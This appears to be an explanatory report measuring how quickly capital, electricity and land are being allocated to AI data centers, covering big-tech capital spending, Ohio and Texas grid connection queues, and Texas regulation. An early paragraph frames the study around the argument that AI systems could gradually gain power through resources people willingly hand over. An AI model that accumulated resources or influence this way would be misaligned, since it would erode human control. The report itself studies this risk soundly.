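# How fast societies are giving energy, land and computing power to AI

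## What is being allocated to AI, and how it is counted

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling. Companies get the money, chips, electricity and land to build and run these sites through ordinary transactions, such as when a bank makes a loan, a farmer sells a field, a utility promises power or a county board rezones a few hundred acres. The amounts have grown quickly since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Published figures that look alike often measure different things, so it takes some care to work out how quickly.

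These measurements matter partly because AI systems might gain political power if people willingly hand over enough resources, through purchases and permits that make sense to everyone who signs them. People who worry about AI more often picture a system that seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose influence step by step, without any takeover. Whether this happens depends partly on how fast the resources are moving and whether anyone could take them back.

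### What goes into a data center

Servers, the computers that process data, use on average about 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage uses about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling ranges from about 7% in the most efficient large sites to over 30% in some corporate ones.

An AI data center differs from other data centers mainly in its chips. AI models need accelerators, processors that do many calculations at once, of which the best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Operators pack accelerators close together so that they can exchange data quickly, which concentrates the heat. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts,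 about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so these sites use liquid cooling.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and Epoch AI puts the cost of construction and computing equipment at $32 billion. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. The developer, Crusoe, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts (GW) two years after starting construction. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. At that capacity, the campus would take about $27 billion and 730 acres per gigawatt. According to the IEA, a traditional data center uses between 10 and 25 megawatts, so Abilene at full size would use at least 48 times as much power.

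### Why electricity is the yardstick

Electricity is a better common unit than dollars, acres or chips. Prices change, an acre can hold a server hall or a parking lot, and a new chip does far more than a three-year-old one. Utilities and grid operators record who has requested electricity and who is using it, and companies choose sites largely by where they can get it. Chip counts can also be converted into watts, because every chip has a rated power. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold through 2025 by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the servers, networking, cooling and other equipment around them. The result was about 30 GW.

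That is the power the chips would need if they all ran at full capacity at once. Actual use is lower, and some chips sold late in the year were not yet in use.

Gigawatts also understate the growth of compute, or computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI reports its computing in gigawatts, and its total roughly tripled from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled over the same year, from the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million.

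### Power and energy

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, and is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh) for large users. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. If it averages 80% of that load, it uses about 7 TWh. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, an average draw of about 1 GW.

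A published figure in gigawatts may be the size of a data center's power connection, which readers can mistake for its average draw. Data centers rarely use all the power they have reserved, because they keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance and fill up with servers gradually. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that average use is around 50% of connection capacity, but they note that this figure is poorly documented. Their central forecast for American data centers in 2030 is 649 TWh, an average draw of 74 GW. At 50% use, the same data centers would need 148 GW of connections.

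Power can be counted for the computers alone, which is called IT power, or for the whole site, including cooling and losses. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI site running in November 2026 was Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. For a company like Amazon, Epoch AI's standard allowance for cooling and losses is another 20% at peak, which would bring the whole site to about 1,240 megawatts.

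### Requested, committed, in use

An allocation passes through three stages. A resource is *requested* when someone asks for it, *committed* when a contract, a permit or money binds someone to provide it, and *in use* when the site is consuming it. Money and land go through the same stages as electricity. For example, a county may receive a rezoning application, approve it, and then wait years for a building.

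The gap between the first two is unusually clear in Ohio. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2025, 50 data center customers were interested in buying a total of 30 GW from AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility. Demand from all of the utility's existing customers had peaked at between 8 and 10.5 GW in recent years. In July the state regulator ordered a new tariff, the set of prices and terms on which a utility sells power. Under it, a large data center would pay a minimum monthly charge on up to 85% of the capacity it contracted for, according to the law firm Vorys. The contract would run for at least eight years after a start-up period of up to four.

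Developers then filed formal study requests for about 13 GW at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. They signed contracts for 5.6 GW.

The 30 GW requested from one Ohio utility would use 263 TWh a year if it ran continuously, more than the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues estimate all US data centers used in 2024. The 5.6 GW under contract would use about 25 TWh a year at the 50% use they assume for connections. Treating the requests as a forecast of consumption would therefore overstate it by a factor of about ten.

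AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association contends that the utility's figures were inflated from the start, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). By either explanation, the 30 GW figure overstated how much power customers would pay for.

Requests are high elsewhere too. About 140 proposed data centers in Britain could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. In Texas, requests reached about 474 GW in August 2026, while large users there were observed drawing 5.9 GW as of April, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

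"Committed" demand can include agreements of different strength. American Electric Power, the parent of AEP Ohio, told the regional grid operator in September 2025 that take-or-pay contracts backed 77% of its projects through 2030 and letters of agreement backed the other 23% (AEP, 2025). A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay whether or not it uses the power. Dominion Energy, the main utility for Virginia's data centers, uses "contracted" for three levels of agreement: a letter authorizing engineering work on a substation, a letter authorizing construction, and an agreement for electric service. Together these totaled about 47 GW in the autumn of 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). The data centers that Dominion already served drew 4 GW when demand on its system peaked that year, according to a letter from the company (Blackwell, 2026). A growth rate calculated from 4 GW to 47 GW would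 mean very little, because the first figure is power in use and the second is power under agreement.

### How much of it is AI

Data centers also hold email, bank records, video and company software, so figures for data centers include more than AI. Analysts estimate AI's share in several ways, and the estimate depends on the method.

One way to estimate AI's electricity use is to count what its machines consume. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI servers will use 175 of the 565 TWh that the world's data centers consume in 2026, or 31%. Conventional servers will use 195 TWh, and cooling and other infrastructure another 195. But much of that cooling serves the AI machines. Dividing the infrastructure's electricity between AI and conventional servers in proportion to their own use raises AI's share to 47%. That is probably too high, since AI sites tend to cool efficiently. Smith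 and colleagues estimate that in 2024 American facilities serving AI equipment needed only about 14.5% more electricity than their computers used, compared with 45% for the average data center. Adding 14.5% to the AI servers' 175 TWh brings AI's share to about 35%.

Other analysts, including the IEA, count buildings. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use grew 50% in 2025 at "AI-focused" data centers and 17% at all data centers. Gartner counts servers instead, and puts growth in AI servers' electricity use at 84% for the same year. Its count includes AI servers in mixed buildings, which the IEA's "AI-focused" figure leaves out.

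Nobody meters AI's electricity directly at national scale, so these estimates all come from models. Smith and colleagues use sales data. They take the number of servers shipped, remove AI servers after five years, multiply the remaining number by an average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year, and add electricity for cooling. The average power depends on how busy the servers are, and there is little evidence on that. The researchers assume that servers training AI models work at 80% of capacity, while those answering users reach only 20% by 2030, because operators must install enough of them for the busiest hours. When they raise that 20% to 30%, and make the same change to the power an idle AI server draws, the forecast for all American data centers in 2030 rises by a fifth.

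Estimates differ even for the total electricity that data centers use. According to Tom's Hardware, Gartner puts US use in 2026 at about 204 TWh, including roughly 68 TWh for dedicated AI data centers. Extending Smith and colleagues' central case from 2024 at their own growth rates gives about 300 TWh for the US in the same year.

"AI" computing includes selecting posts and advertisements for social networks as well as running chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their share.

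### Who decides

No single body hands these resources over. A typical American project needs agreement, or at least no veto, from most of the following.

| Who | What they decide | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | How much to spend, and whether to build or rent | Orders for chips and construction |
| Lender | Whether to finance what the company does not pay for itself | A loan or bond agreement |
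| Landowner | Whether to sell or lease the site | A sale or lease |
| Zoning board or county council | Whether a data center may stand there | A rezoning or permit |
| Utility | When it will supply power, and on what terms | A service contract |
| Grid operator | How much load the regional network can carry | Approval to connect |
| State regulator | What rules and prices apply to the utility | A formal order |
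| Voter | Who holds local and state office, and sometimes a ballot question | An election result |

The order of these decisions varies, and several overlap. Lenders have become more important as projects have grown. The IEA judges that data center investment is now too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, which makes the pace of building sensitive to investor sentiment. Utilities and regulators often act together. For example, AEP Ohio proposed stricter terms in May 2024, and the state commission approved them 14 months later, after a settlement that included the state's consumer advocate.

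The main power voters and local officials have is to refuse projects. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 16 American data centers in 2025, worth a combined $64 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026, Maine lawmakers approved a temporary statewide halt on new projects and sent it to the governor.

Each of these parties rules on a project, a contract or a set of terms, but none is responsible for deciding how much electricity or land AI should have in total. Until 2026, even the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, studied large connection requests one at a time, and a new project could invalidate the studies of those ahead of it. On June 2, its board adopted rules for studying requests together, and the state regulator approved them on June 18, according to ERCOT (2026). Developers in the first group will have until about June 2027 to post financial security and prove that they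 control their sites.

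## Money: the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Four American companies pay for a large part of the world's AI data centers: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram). Their boards set the budgets. Because their shares are publicly traded, the companies must publish results every three months, which makes money easier to follow than electricity or land. The main figure is capital spending, or capex, the amount a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment.

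### What the four companies have spent

According to their annual accounts, the four companies' combined capital spending was about $150 billion in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of their spending, puts the total for the first nine months of 2026 at over $515 billion. Third-quarter spending was over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The tally's growth rates imply about $114 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and $133 billion and $172 billion for the first two quarters of 2026.

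The companies' own figures support the total. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) lists Alphabet's spending as $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then $27.9 billion, $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and $51.4 billion in the next four quarters. Alphabet (2026) reported $80.6 billion for the first half of 2026 in its June filing, which matches those quarterly figures. Microsoft reported $45.2 billion for the third quarter, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

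Amazon's figure depends on how capital spending is defined. Fitzgerald reports $78.7 billion, including finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. 鲍 (2026) reports $75.9 billion in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call. With the lower figure, the four companies' total would be about $207 billion.

| Company | Q3 2026 | Change from Q3 2025 | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
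|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | +114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about +30% | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | +84% | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Alphabet says that months or years can pass between buying an asset and putting it into service, because it buys land first, then builds, then installs servers in phases. Some of the $210 billion therefore paid for capacity that will start operating in 2027 or later.

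### Guidance for 2026 and 2027

The capital spending forecasts for 2026 that the companies gave investors rose by at least $80 billion between the start of the year and July, then barely changed. Amazon forecast about $200 billion in February and raised that by 10% in July. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $20 billion between January and October. A year earlier, it had forecast $70 billion to $72 billion for 2025, according to Newsday, so its budget roughly doubled.

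Only Microsoft cut its forecast, by $5 billion in October, because outside companies were late delivering data center capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. The small fall in the four companies' total was therefore due to construction delays rather than less willingness to spend.

To meet their October guidance, the four companies would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter of 2026, about as much as in the third. Alphabet would have to increase its spending sharply, to between $63 billion and $73 billion, while Amazon would have to cut its spending. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026), including $89.9 billion in the first nine months (CRN, *Amazon Q3 Results*, 2025). Combining those numbers with its cash flow reports gives about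 $173 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves $47 billion of its forecast for the last three. Unless Amazon's spending falls by more than a third from the third quarter to the fourth, the company will exceed its forecast. In 2025 it exceeded its October forecast of about $125 billion by $3 billion.

The companies have not yet given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects capital spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. That would be about 37% more than the guidance for 2026, a much smaller percentage rise than in 2026 but a larger dollar rise than in any year before 2026.

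### The part that is not for AI

None of the four companies publishes a figure for AI alone. Amazon's $220 billion is the most mixed total, because it also covers robots and satellites. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. Fitzgerald gives AWS's share as over 73%, but his own dollar figures work out at 65%. The remaining $27.6 billion went to the rest of Amazon, which is mainly a retail business. That is about 13% of what all four companies spent.

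Alphabet says the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went into technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. About 65% of that went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centers. But Google's servers also run Search, YouTube and Gmail, and AWS customers still use ordinary servers for non-AI software. Subtracting spending by Amazon's divisions other than AWS from the four companies' total leaves about $183 billion for the quarter, which is better treated as a rough ceiling on AI spending than as an estimate.

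### Where the money comes from

A company can pay for a data center with the cash its business brings in. The cash left after capital spending is its free cash flow, which it can use to pay dividends, buy back shares or build up savings. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

The four companies' combined free cash flow fell 70% to $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon's quarterly reports show the change over three years. In the table, capital spending is the difference between the other two columns.

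| Amazon, twelve months to | Cash from operations | Capital spending, net | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $71.7bn | $50.3bn | $21.4bn |
| September 2024 | $112.7bn | $65.0bn | $47.7bn |
| September 2025 | $130.7bn | $115.9bn | $14.8bn |
| March 2026 | $148.5bn | $147.3bn | $1.2bn |
| June 2026 | $161.4bn | $169.0bn | –$7.6bn |
| September 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | –$42.4bn |

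The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2024, and those for 2025 from the same report a year later (Amazon, 2025). The next two rows come from its reports for the first quarter (Amazon, 2026) and second quarter (Amazon, 2026) of 2026, and the last row from 鲍. Amazon's cash from operations rose 29% in the final year, but its capital spending rose 82%.

Meta's free cash flow also turned slightly negative, at –$2.12 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 26% from a year earlier while costs rose 68%, so its operating income fell 37%. AI was only part of the cause, since Meta also had billions of dollars in legal settlements to pay, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

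Alphabet has gone furthest in raising outside money. In the third quarter its capital spending was $51.4 billion, more than the $42.3 billion its operations brought in. It sold $28.7 billion of notes (a form of bond) and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back none of its own stock. In the first half of the year it had borrowed $51.8 billion by selling notes in dollars and five other currencies. It had also raised about $49.5 billion in June from new shares, including $10 billion from an affiliate of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and $19 billion of preferred stock that will later convert into ordinary shares.

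Altogether, Alphabet raised about $142 billion from investors in nine months, more than the $132 billion it spent on property and equipment. At the end of June, it still held $242.5 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly, even after spending $35.4 billion on two acquisitions. Outside money let it expand without using up that reserve, but borrowing increased its interest expense from $261 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.28 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

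The companies also lease buildings, which spares them from paying for those buildings up front. At the end of June, Alphabet had committed to $85.2 billion in future payments on leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. These leases will start between 2026 and 2031 and last for up to 26 years. By the end of September, the figure was $130.5 billion, including energy leases (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

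Meta owns 20% of joint ventures for data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Its partners have to fund the other 80%, about $33 billion, and Meta will rent the finished buildings. Capital spending therefore understates how much construction these companies cause, because landlords and investment partners pay for part of it and the tech companies pay them rent later.

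### Purchase commitments

A company can change its guidance from one quarter to the next without owing anyone anything, as Microsoft did in October. A purchase commitment is a contract with a supplier, so a buyer that changes its mind has to take the goods and pay for them, renegotiate, or face a claim for breach.

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its capital budget for the year. The total had risen by $113 billion from $811.0 billion three months earlier. That increase was more than double what Alphabet spent on property and equipment in the same quarter.

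Most of the June total was for technical infrastructure and inventory, under long-term supply agreements and open purchase orders. The rest included licenses for content, such as video, and take-or-pay contracts for energy. About $200.7 billion was due within a year. That is roughly equal to Alphabet's capital budget for 2026, though the two do not cover exactly the same things.

Not all of the $924 billion is for Alphabet's own AI. Google has begun selling complete systems built around its AI chips, called TPUs, so some of the inventory will go to customers. Fixed content licenses are a much smaller item, at $7.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Alphabet's accounts. In other ways the total is too low, because Alphabet counts only the minimum quantity or price when a contract has variable terms and leaves out energy agreements that have no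 fixed minimum.

Alphabet has also agreed to pay for data centers and power equipment if the companies that ordered or rented them fail to, an arrangement it calls a backstop. These guarantees had a maximum value of $98.5 billion at the end of September. If a company defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space. The guarantees would cost it the most in a general downturn, when several tenants might fail at once and few others would want the buildings.

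### Money from the public

AI finance spread further beyond the companies' own earnings on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, first sold shares to the public. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

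The $81 billion is more than the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the year to September, but it would pay for less than half of their capital spending in a single quarter. It also shows how willing investors were to put new money into AI, three weeks after selling Alphabet and Amazon shares over those companies' spending.

Anthropic's share offering is closely connected to the four companies' spending. Anthropic is a customer of Amazon, which built the New Carlisle site for it, so money that the public pays for Anthropic's shares can reach Amazon as payment for computing. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, and its reported profit rises when Anthropic's value does. Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 was $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income that came mainly from its Anthropic investments. Most of that gain was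 an increase in the investments' value, which Amazon cannot spend on construction unless it sells some of them.

### The case that spending answers demand

Managers at all these companies describe their spending as an ordinary response to customer demand, and their sales support that description. AWS's revenue grew 39.3% in the third quarter to $46 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48%, and Google Cloud's more than doubled. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.3 million a year, and customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as it could be added.

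These sales are profitable. Google Cloud's operating income rose from $2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $8.8 billion a year later, and AWS's rose from $10.2 billion to $16.6 billion. The companies already have paying customers, unlike in a typical investment mania, when companies build before customers arrive. Microsoft says it cannot serve all of its customers.

Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead. A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed contracts for services it has yet to deliver. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put Google Cloud's backlog at over $460 billion, nearly double the figure three months earlier. By the end of September, Alphabet's total revenue backlog was $567.7 billion. AWS's was $578 billion and had at least doubled in a year. These contracts are a reason to think the purchase commitments are prudent, because a company that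 has sold computing for 2028 needs to order the chips and power in advance.

Jassy also told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that customers want the capacity now. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take its annual revenue from a current rate of $184 billion to about $360 billion.

### The case that it is a bubble

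Sceptics accept that demand is high today but doubt that it will grow enough to pay for what the companies are buying. They expect investors to stop funding the companies' spending when that becomes clear.

In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than their operations brought in. Alphabet's capital spending was 40.3% of its revenue, up from 23.4% a year earlier. Profits do not yet reflect most of this spending, because accountants record the cost of a server or building gradually, as depreciation, over the years it will be used. That quarter, Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation against $51.4 billion of new capital spending. It will have to deduct the difference from its profits in later years, whether or not AI brings in enough revenue to cover it.

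Investors have started to react to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, erasing $500 billion of market value in what Chittum calls the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's fell about 7%. Heavy spending was one reason, but both companies also missed analysts' forecasts, and revenue growth at Google Search had slowed from 17% to 12% in a quarter. Some investors fear that AI is taking business from search, which has paid for most of Alphabet's AI investment. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in late trading after its results. Investors were apparently judging each company by how well its spending was paying off, which is unusual at the height of a bubble.

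Smaller companies have less room for error. CoreWeave rents out AI computing and has no search engine or online store to support it. Fortune (2025) reported in November that CoreWeave's operating margin had dropped from 20% to 4% and that it had $9.7 billion in bills coming due. Some analysts thought its commitments were too large for its revenue. That evidence is a year old, and CoreWeave's position is weak evidence about Amazon's. CoreWeave's position still matters because large companies rent capacity from smaller ones and sometimes guarantee their leases, so financial trouble at a smaller company could spread to larger ones.

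The backlogs are also uncertain because they are worth only what customers can pay, and AI developers are spending money raised from investors. Some contracts are with related companies. Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, though this is only 3% of the total. Alphabet warned investors in its June filing that if partners or customers failed to meet their obligations, it could end up with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

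The two sides mostly disagree about timing. Sales, profits and shortages all confirm that the demand exists in 2026, but it is harder to say whether it will last until the bills are due. Alphabet has promised suppliers $924 billion, while its customers have promised it $568 billion. Much of the difference must come from its advertising business or from cloud customers who have not yet signed contracts. Alphabet could manage this, with almost $120 billion of revenue in a single quarter, but it is betting on continued growth.

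A correction would also take time to affect construction. Share prices can fall in a day, and Alphabet told investors that trouble in the capital markets could restrict what it invests. But a lower share price does not reduce the $200 billion of commitments that fell due within a year of June 2026. The companies had already repeated their 2026 guidance when Alphabet's and Amazon's shares fell in late October, so their next results, in early 2027, will be the first chance to see whether those losses have changed any budgets.

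## Electricity requests: the Texas connection queue

In most of Texas, powering a data center means connecting to the grid of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Anyone who wants more than 75 megawatts at one site has to enter the large load queue, a list of projects waiting for a connection. According to ERCOT, 75 megawatts is about what 18,750 homes draw at peak hours. ERCOT has published the size of the queue since late 2022, so we can compare how fast companies have asked for power with how fast they have started using it.

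### How the requests grew

In September 2022, the queue held requests for 38.1 GW, according to *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* by lli-radar, an independent tracker that compiles ERCOT's slide decks. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* gives 63 GW for the end of 2024 and about 226 GW for November 2025. ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW in June 2026, and Governor Greg Abbott put the total at about 474 GW on August 3. Requests grew about twelvefold in four years and slightly more than doubled in the last nine months.

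Much of the queue's recent growth came in March 2026, when it grew by 172 GW. Most of that increase came from 137 new applications that ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) listed in mid-March. They total about 140 GW, an average of just over 1 GW each. The queue has changed much less since then. It was 445.8 GW in April, 438 GW in June and 474 GW in August. Any growth rate for the queue therefore depends heavily on whether the period includes March 2026.

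Data centers made up about 77% of the requested power (about 174 GW) in November 2025 and about 90% (about 427 GW) in August 2026, while requests from all other users stayed at roughly 50 GW. ERCOT's totals do not show how many of the data centers would run AI. In October 2025, 80 projects were expected to need more than 1 GW each, and most applicants hoped to start up by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*.

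When ERCOT published its June figure, the most power its customers had ever drawn at one time was 85.5 GW, in August 2023. Demand reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, according to *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) from EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. The requests in August were 5.2 times the July record.

Texas is adding power plants and power lines much more slowly than this. Latitude Media reports that the state added about 23 GW of generation between 2024 and 2025 and expected another 9 GW in early 2026. Developers have asked to connect another 457 GW, of which 71% is solar power and batteries, but that queue also includes projects that may never be built. Transmission projects in progress on the ERCOT grid will cost about $55.5 billion, while projects that entered service between January and mid-July 2026 cost about $0.6 billion, according to ERCOT (2026).

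ERCOT forecasts that peak demand will reach 154 GW by 2035 (DiGangi, 2026, *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*), which is 63 GW above the July record. Even if large users accounted for all of that increase, it would equal only 13% of what they had requested by August.

### From application to operation

A new request starts in the category "No Studies Submitted" and stays there until ERCOT has enough information to begin a review. Engineers then study whether the grid can carry the load and what new equipment it would need. If ERCOT approves the studies, the developer can proceed toward a connection but still needs separate approval to energize, or switch on the supply. ERCOT moves the project into its last category when it observes the site operating.

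ERCOT (2026) gave a full breakdown of the queue in its report for April:

| Status | What it means | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Studies Submitted | ERCOT lacks the information to start a review, or has reviewed the load and not approved it | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT Review | ERCOT is examining the project's studies | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Section 9.5 Requirements Met | The project has met the planning requirements that come before approval to energize | 22 GW | 5% |
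| Approved to Energize but Not Operational | The site may switch on, but ERCOT has not seen it operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Observed Energized | The site is operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

Almost three quarters of the requested power was in the first category, for which a developer needs little more than an application. Only about 31 GW, or 7%, had passed ERCOT's review.

Even the 5.9 GW in the last row overstates how much power large users draw at once, because ERCOT adds up each site's highest demand on record, and these peaks occurred at different times. ERCOT also publishes a monthly version, which adds up each site's highest demand in that month. This total was 4.37 GW in July 2026, out of 9.46 GW with approval to energize. The most that large users drew at the same moment was 3.8 GW, according to the March update.

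According to the tracker lli-radar, operating load is 3.9 GW, or 0.9% of the 439 GW queue. The operating figure dates from March and the queue figure from May, but ERCOT's later figures, 4.37 GW operating in July and 474 GW requested by August, also give 0.9%.

| | March 2026 | July–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | about 410 GW | about 474 GW | +64 GW |
| Approved to energize | 9.04 GW | 9.46 GW | +0.41 GW |
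| Operating (sum of monthly peaks) | 3.88 GW | 4.37 GW | +0.49 GW |

Over these months, requests rose about 130 times as much as operating load. At that pace, operating load would grow by about 1.5 GW a year, somewhat more than the planned size of the Stargate campus in Abilene. That is a large annual increase for one state, but a very small fraction of the queue.

The 0.9% ratio would be low even if every applicant were serious, because most of the requests are less than a year old and a large data center takes years to build. The 2022 queue is a fairer test, because those applicants have had almost four years to build. Even if all the sites operating in July 2026 had been on the September 2022 list, they would make up only 11% of its 38.1 GW. Sites with approval to energize would make up 25%.

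### Why the queue overstates demand

A company that needs one campus can apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. If it files four requests for 1 GW each, the queue grows by 4 GW. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the requests to large technology companies comparing sites this way, and calls the surplus "phantom" load. Outsiders can't easily count the duplicates because ERCOT publishes only totals for the queue.

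Applying has also been cheap compared with building. A developer can secure some land, announce a capacity and request a connection before it has financing or a customer. If power is scarce, a good chance of a connection makes land more valuable, so a speculator may apply in the hope of selling the site to a technology company. When ERCOT studied projects one at a time, a project that applied early could also claim spare capacity before its rivals.

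Serious applicants inflate the figure too, because they request the power they will need when a campus is complete. The April total covers load expected by 2033, and the 137 applications from March extend to 2036. A site may take five years after opening to reach its full demand, and even then it rarely draws all the power it has reserved.

All this makes it hard to decide how many power lines to build. If ERCOT plans for projects that never appear, other customers may have to help pay for unused lines, but if it discounts real projects too heavily, there will be no capacity for them. According to Data Center Frontier, ERCOT considered reducing the forecasts by a "realization rate", the share of expected computing load that had materialized in the past. ERCOT instead recommended that planners count the projects that passed new entry requirements.

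Utilities say much of the demand is real. Early in 2026, AEP Texas, a sister company of AEP Ohio, had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, 88% of it from data centers, including crypto miners. That equals 45% of the state's record peak. It also exceeds the 31 GW that had passed ERCOT's review statewide by April, so many of these customers signed contracts with the utility before the grid operator cleared them. AEP cautions that the timing depends on the availability of resources.

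### Senate Bill 6: fees, disclosure and emergency cut-off

Texas lawmakers responded to the growth with Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which Abbott signed in June 2025. The law sets conditions for new users of 75 megawatts or more. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site. The applicant must also tell the utility about any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one.

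The $100,000 fee alone is unlikely to deter a well-funded company. It is about 0.0004% of the cost of a 1 GW campus, at Abilene's cost of about $27 billion per gigawatt. Disclosure works better against duplicates because it helps utilities identify them, but a company may still apply in several places. AEP Texas also asks for proof of financial capability or commitment and construction money in advance, which would cost a speculator far more than the study fee.

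In a severe electricity shortage, a grid operator orders utilities to disconnect some customers so that the whole system does not collapse. SB 6 also requires utilities to be able to cut off large users in these emergencies if they connect after 2025. Before a shortage reaches that point, ERCOT can have large users with backup generators switch to them or reduce their demand. These powers let ERCOT cut or reduce a data center's grid supply for a few hours, but they do not cancel its connection.

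The queue more than doubled after SB 6 passed, but it is too early to conclude that the law failed. Regulators did not expect to finish the rules until late 2026, according to Energy Central.

### Batch Zero

ERCOT's main remedy is the group study that state regulators approved in June 2026. It replaces project-by-project reviews, which ERCOT (2026) said had become "lengthy and repetitive". ERCOT calls the first group of applicants Batch Zero.

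Developers had until July 10 to give their utility the required studies and documents, and utilities had until July 24 to send the material to ERCOT. ERCOT then sorts the projects into three classes:

- **Base load** consists mainly of projects that have already completed the necessary studies. They generally keep the capacity that those studies allotted to them.
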